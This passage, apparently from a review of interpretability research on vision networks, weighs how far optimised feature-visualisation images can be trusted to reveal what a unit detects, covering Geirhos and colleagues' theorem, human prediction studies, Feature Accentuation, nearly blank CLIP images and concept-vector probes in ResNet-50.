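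### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem shows that optimised images can't guarantee correct predictions about a unit. It doesn't show that they usually mislead people about the networks developers actually train. For every unit that somebody predicts correctly, there is another possible unit that would fool them, but training may rarely produce the second one. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open how often training produces such units, though they point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that it could easily produce.

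People do better than chance with optimised images, which suggests that trained units are not typical worst cases. Geirhos and colleagues reply that this success is compatible with the theorem, and that nobody can know in advance whether the prediction will work for a given unit. Their reply is fair for any single unit but less convincing about optimised images as a tool, because a method that works for most trained units is useful even without proof that it will work for the next one. The experimental evidence from the human studies is more worrying, because scores with optimised images fell close to chance once the photographs were no longer at the extremes of the unit's range, and the middle of the range is where the late and early units differ.

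The theorem also assumes that the researcher has only the extremes. In practice, one more input can be enough to identify a unit's formula, as the dog surrounded by water would be for the two weighted sums above. But if nothing is known about the unit, extra inputs bring no guarantee either. Geirhos and colleagues note that two simple functions can share their five or ten highest points and still behave very differently near those points, so the argument also applies to top-activating photographs. Even a thousand inputs from across the range would not be enough, because an unrestricted function could do anything between them. The theorem is therefore a poor reason to prefer real examples to optimised ones, and a better reason to test a unit on many kinds of input or to build networks whose units obey stricter rules.

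The last idea implies that simpler units should be easier to interpret from optimised images. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 InceptionV1 units for which Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had already measured how well people predict activations. They started an optimisation from the photographs that activated each unit most and measured how sharply the gradient changed direction from step to step. People tended to predict a unit's activations better when its gradient turned less in the first steps (a correlation of −0.36 between turning and human scores). But the correlation weakened over the full optimisation, and another measure of how straight the path was had no relation to human scores. The researchers seem right to treat the result as preliminary.

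### Newer methods and the check

Geirhos and colleagues ask anyone who proposes a new kind of optimised image to run the layer-by-layer check on it. *Feature Accentuation*, the method that exaggerates a pattern in a real photograph, ran this check in 2024. Ordinary optimised images again scored badly, but the accentuated images scored above 1, meaning that they correlated with photographs of their class more strongly than those photographs correlated with one another.

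The score between two real photographs is not an upper limit, because a photograph of a dog also contains a sofa or a garden, and exaggerating the dog can make the image more typical of its class than most photographs are. The method also has a built-in advantage, because its penalty keeps the image close to a real photograph inside the network. A moderate penalty worked best overall. A strong one gave excellent scores in the early layers but worse ones later, and with no penalty the network processed the images more like ordinary optimised ones. These results show that a network can process optimised images in much the same way as real ones.

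Tests of other methods have been narrower. Görgün and colleagues compared how a network's last hidden layer represented photographs and optimised images of five dog breeds. VITAL's images were close to photographs of the right breed, while the older Fourier images were far from all the photographs. DeepInversion's images were also in the right groups, although it was hard to recognise a dog in them. An image can therefore resemble photographs in a late layer without making sense to people.

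*Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, October 2026) gives a more extreme example. The researchers optimised images that stayed almost entirely white, with about 0.3% of the colour values changed. In CLIP, these images matched the captions of their target classes better than real photographs did, with an average similarity of 0.33 compared with 0.27. When the researchers gradually blended such an image into a photograph of the class, the match often dropped sharply and then recovered as the photograph became dominant. They conclude that the two kinds of image match the caption in different ways. The drop is only suggestive evidence for this, since a blend of two ordinary photographs might also match worse than either. But the high similarity of nearly blank images is a clear warning against judging optimised images by the network's output alone.

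### Exploring and confirming

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimised images for exploring rather than confirming, and always combining them with other evidence, such as real examples. In exploratory work, an image is useful if it suggests an idea worth testing, even if the idea turns out to be wrong. For example, an optimised image full of fur can suggest that a supposed dog detector responds to fur. Confirming this idea requires a test it could fail, such as measuring the unit's response to new photographs of carpets and hairless dogs. More optimised images of fur would add little, because any oddity in how the network processes the first one probably affects the rest.

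The advice is stricter for outside auditors: whoever controls a model can make its optimised images misleading while its behaviour on photographs barely changes.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) illustrate both stages in *Probing the Probes*. They studied concept vectors in ResNet-50, which are directions found by training a classifier to recognise a concept, such as "car", from a layer's activations. They trained one kind of vector only to detect whether a photograph contained a car, and another to mark where the car was.

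For the first kind of vector, the best-matching photographs showed whole scenes with roads, plants and buildings, while for the second they showed shiny car parts. The optimised images showed a similar difference. Those for the first kind had more road around cars, more water around boats and more grass or hay around horses than those for the second. The researchers judged this agreement by eye. It doesn't contradict the layer-by-layer check, since two images can show the same things and still activate different units on the way to a late layer.

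Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that the optimised images exposed such irrelevant features better than the real ones did. This may be partly because they chose the real examples for each concept from 100 photographs that all contained it. A road under a car is easy to overlook in a photograph but stands out in an image built from noise.

The pictures suggested that the first kind of vector relied on backgrounds, and the researchers then tested this by replacing the background of each test photograph with a random one that did not contain the concept. Average accuracy fell from 83% to 55% for the first kind of vector, but only from 63% to 59% for the second. Guessing gives 50%.
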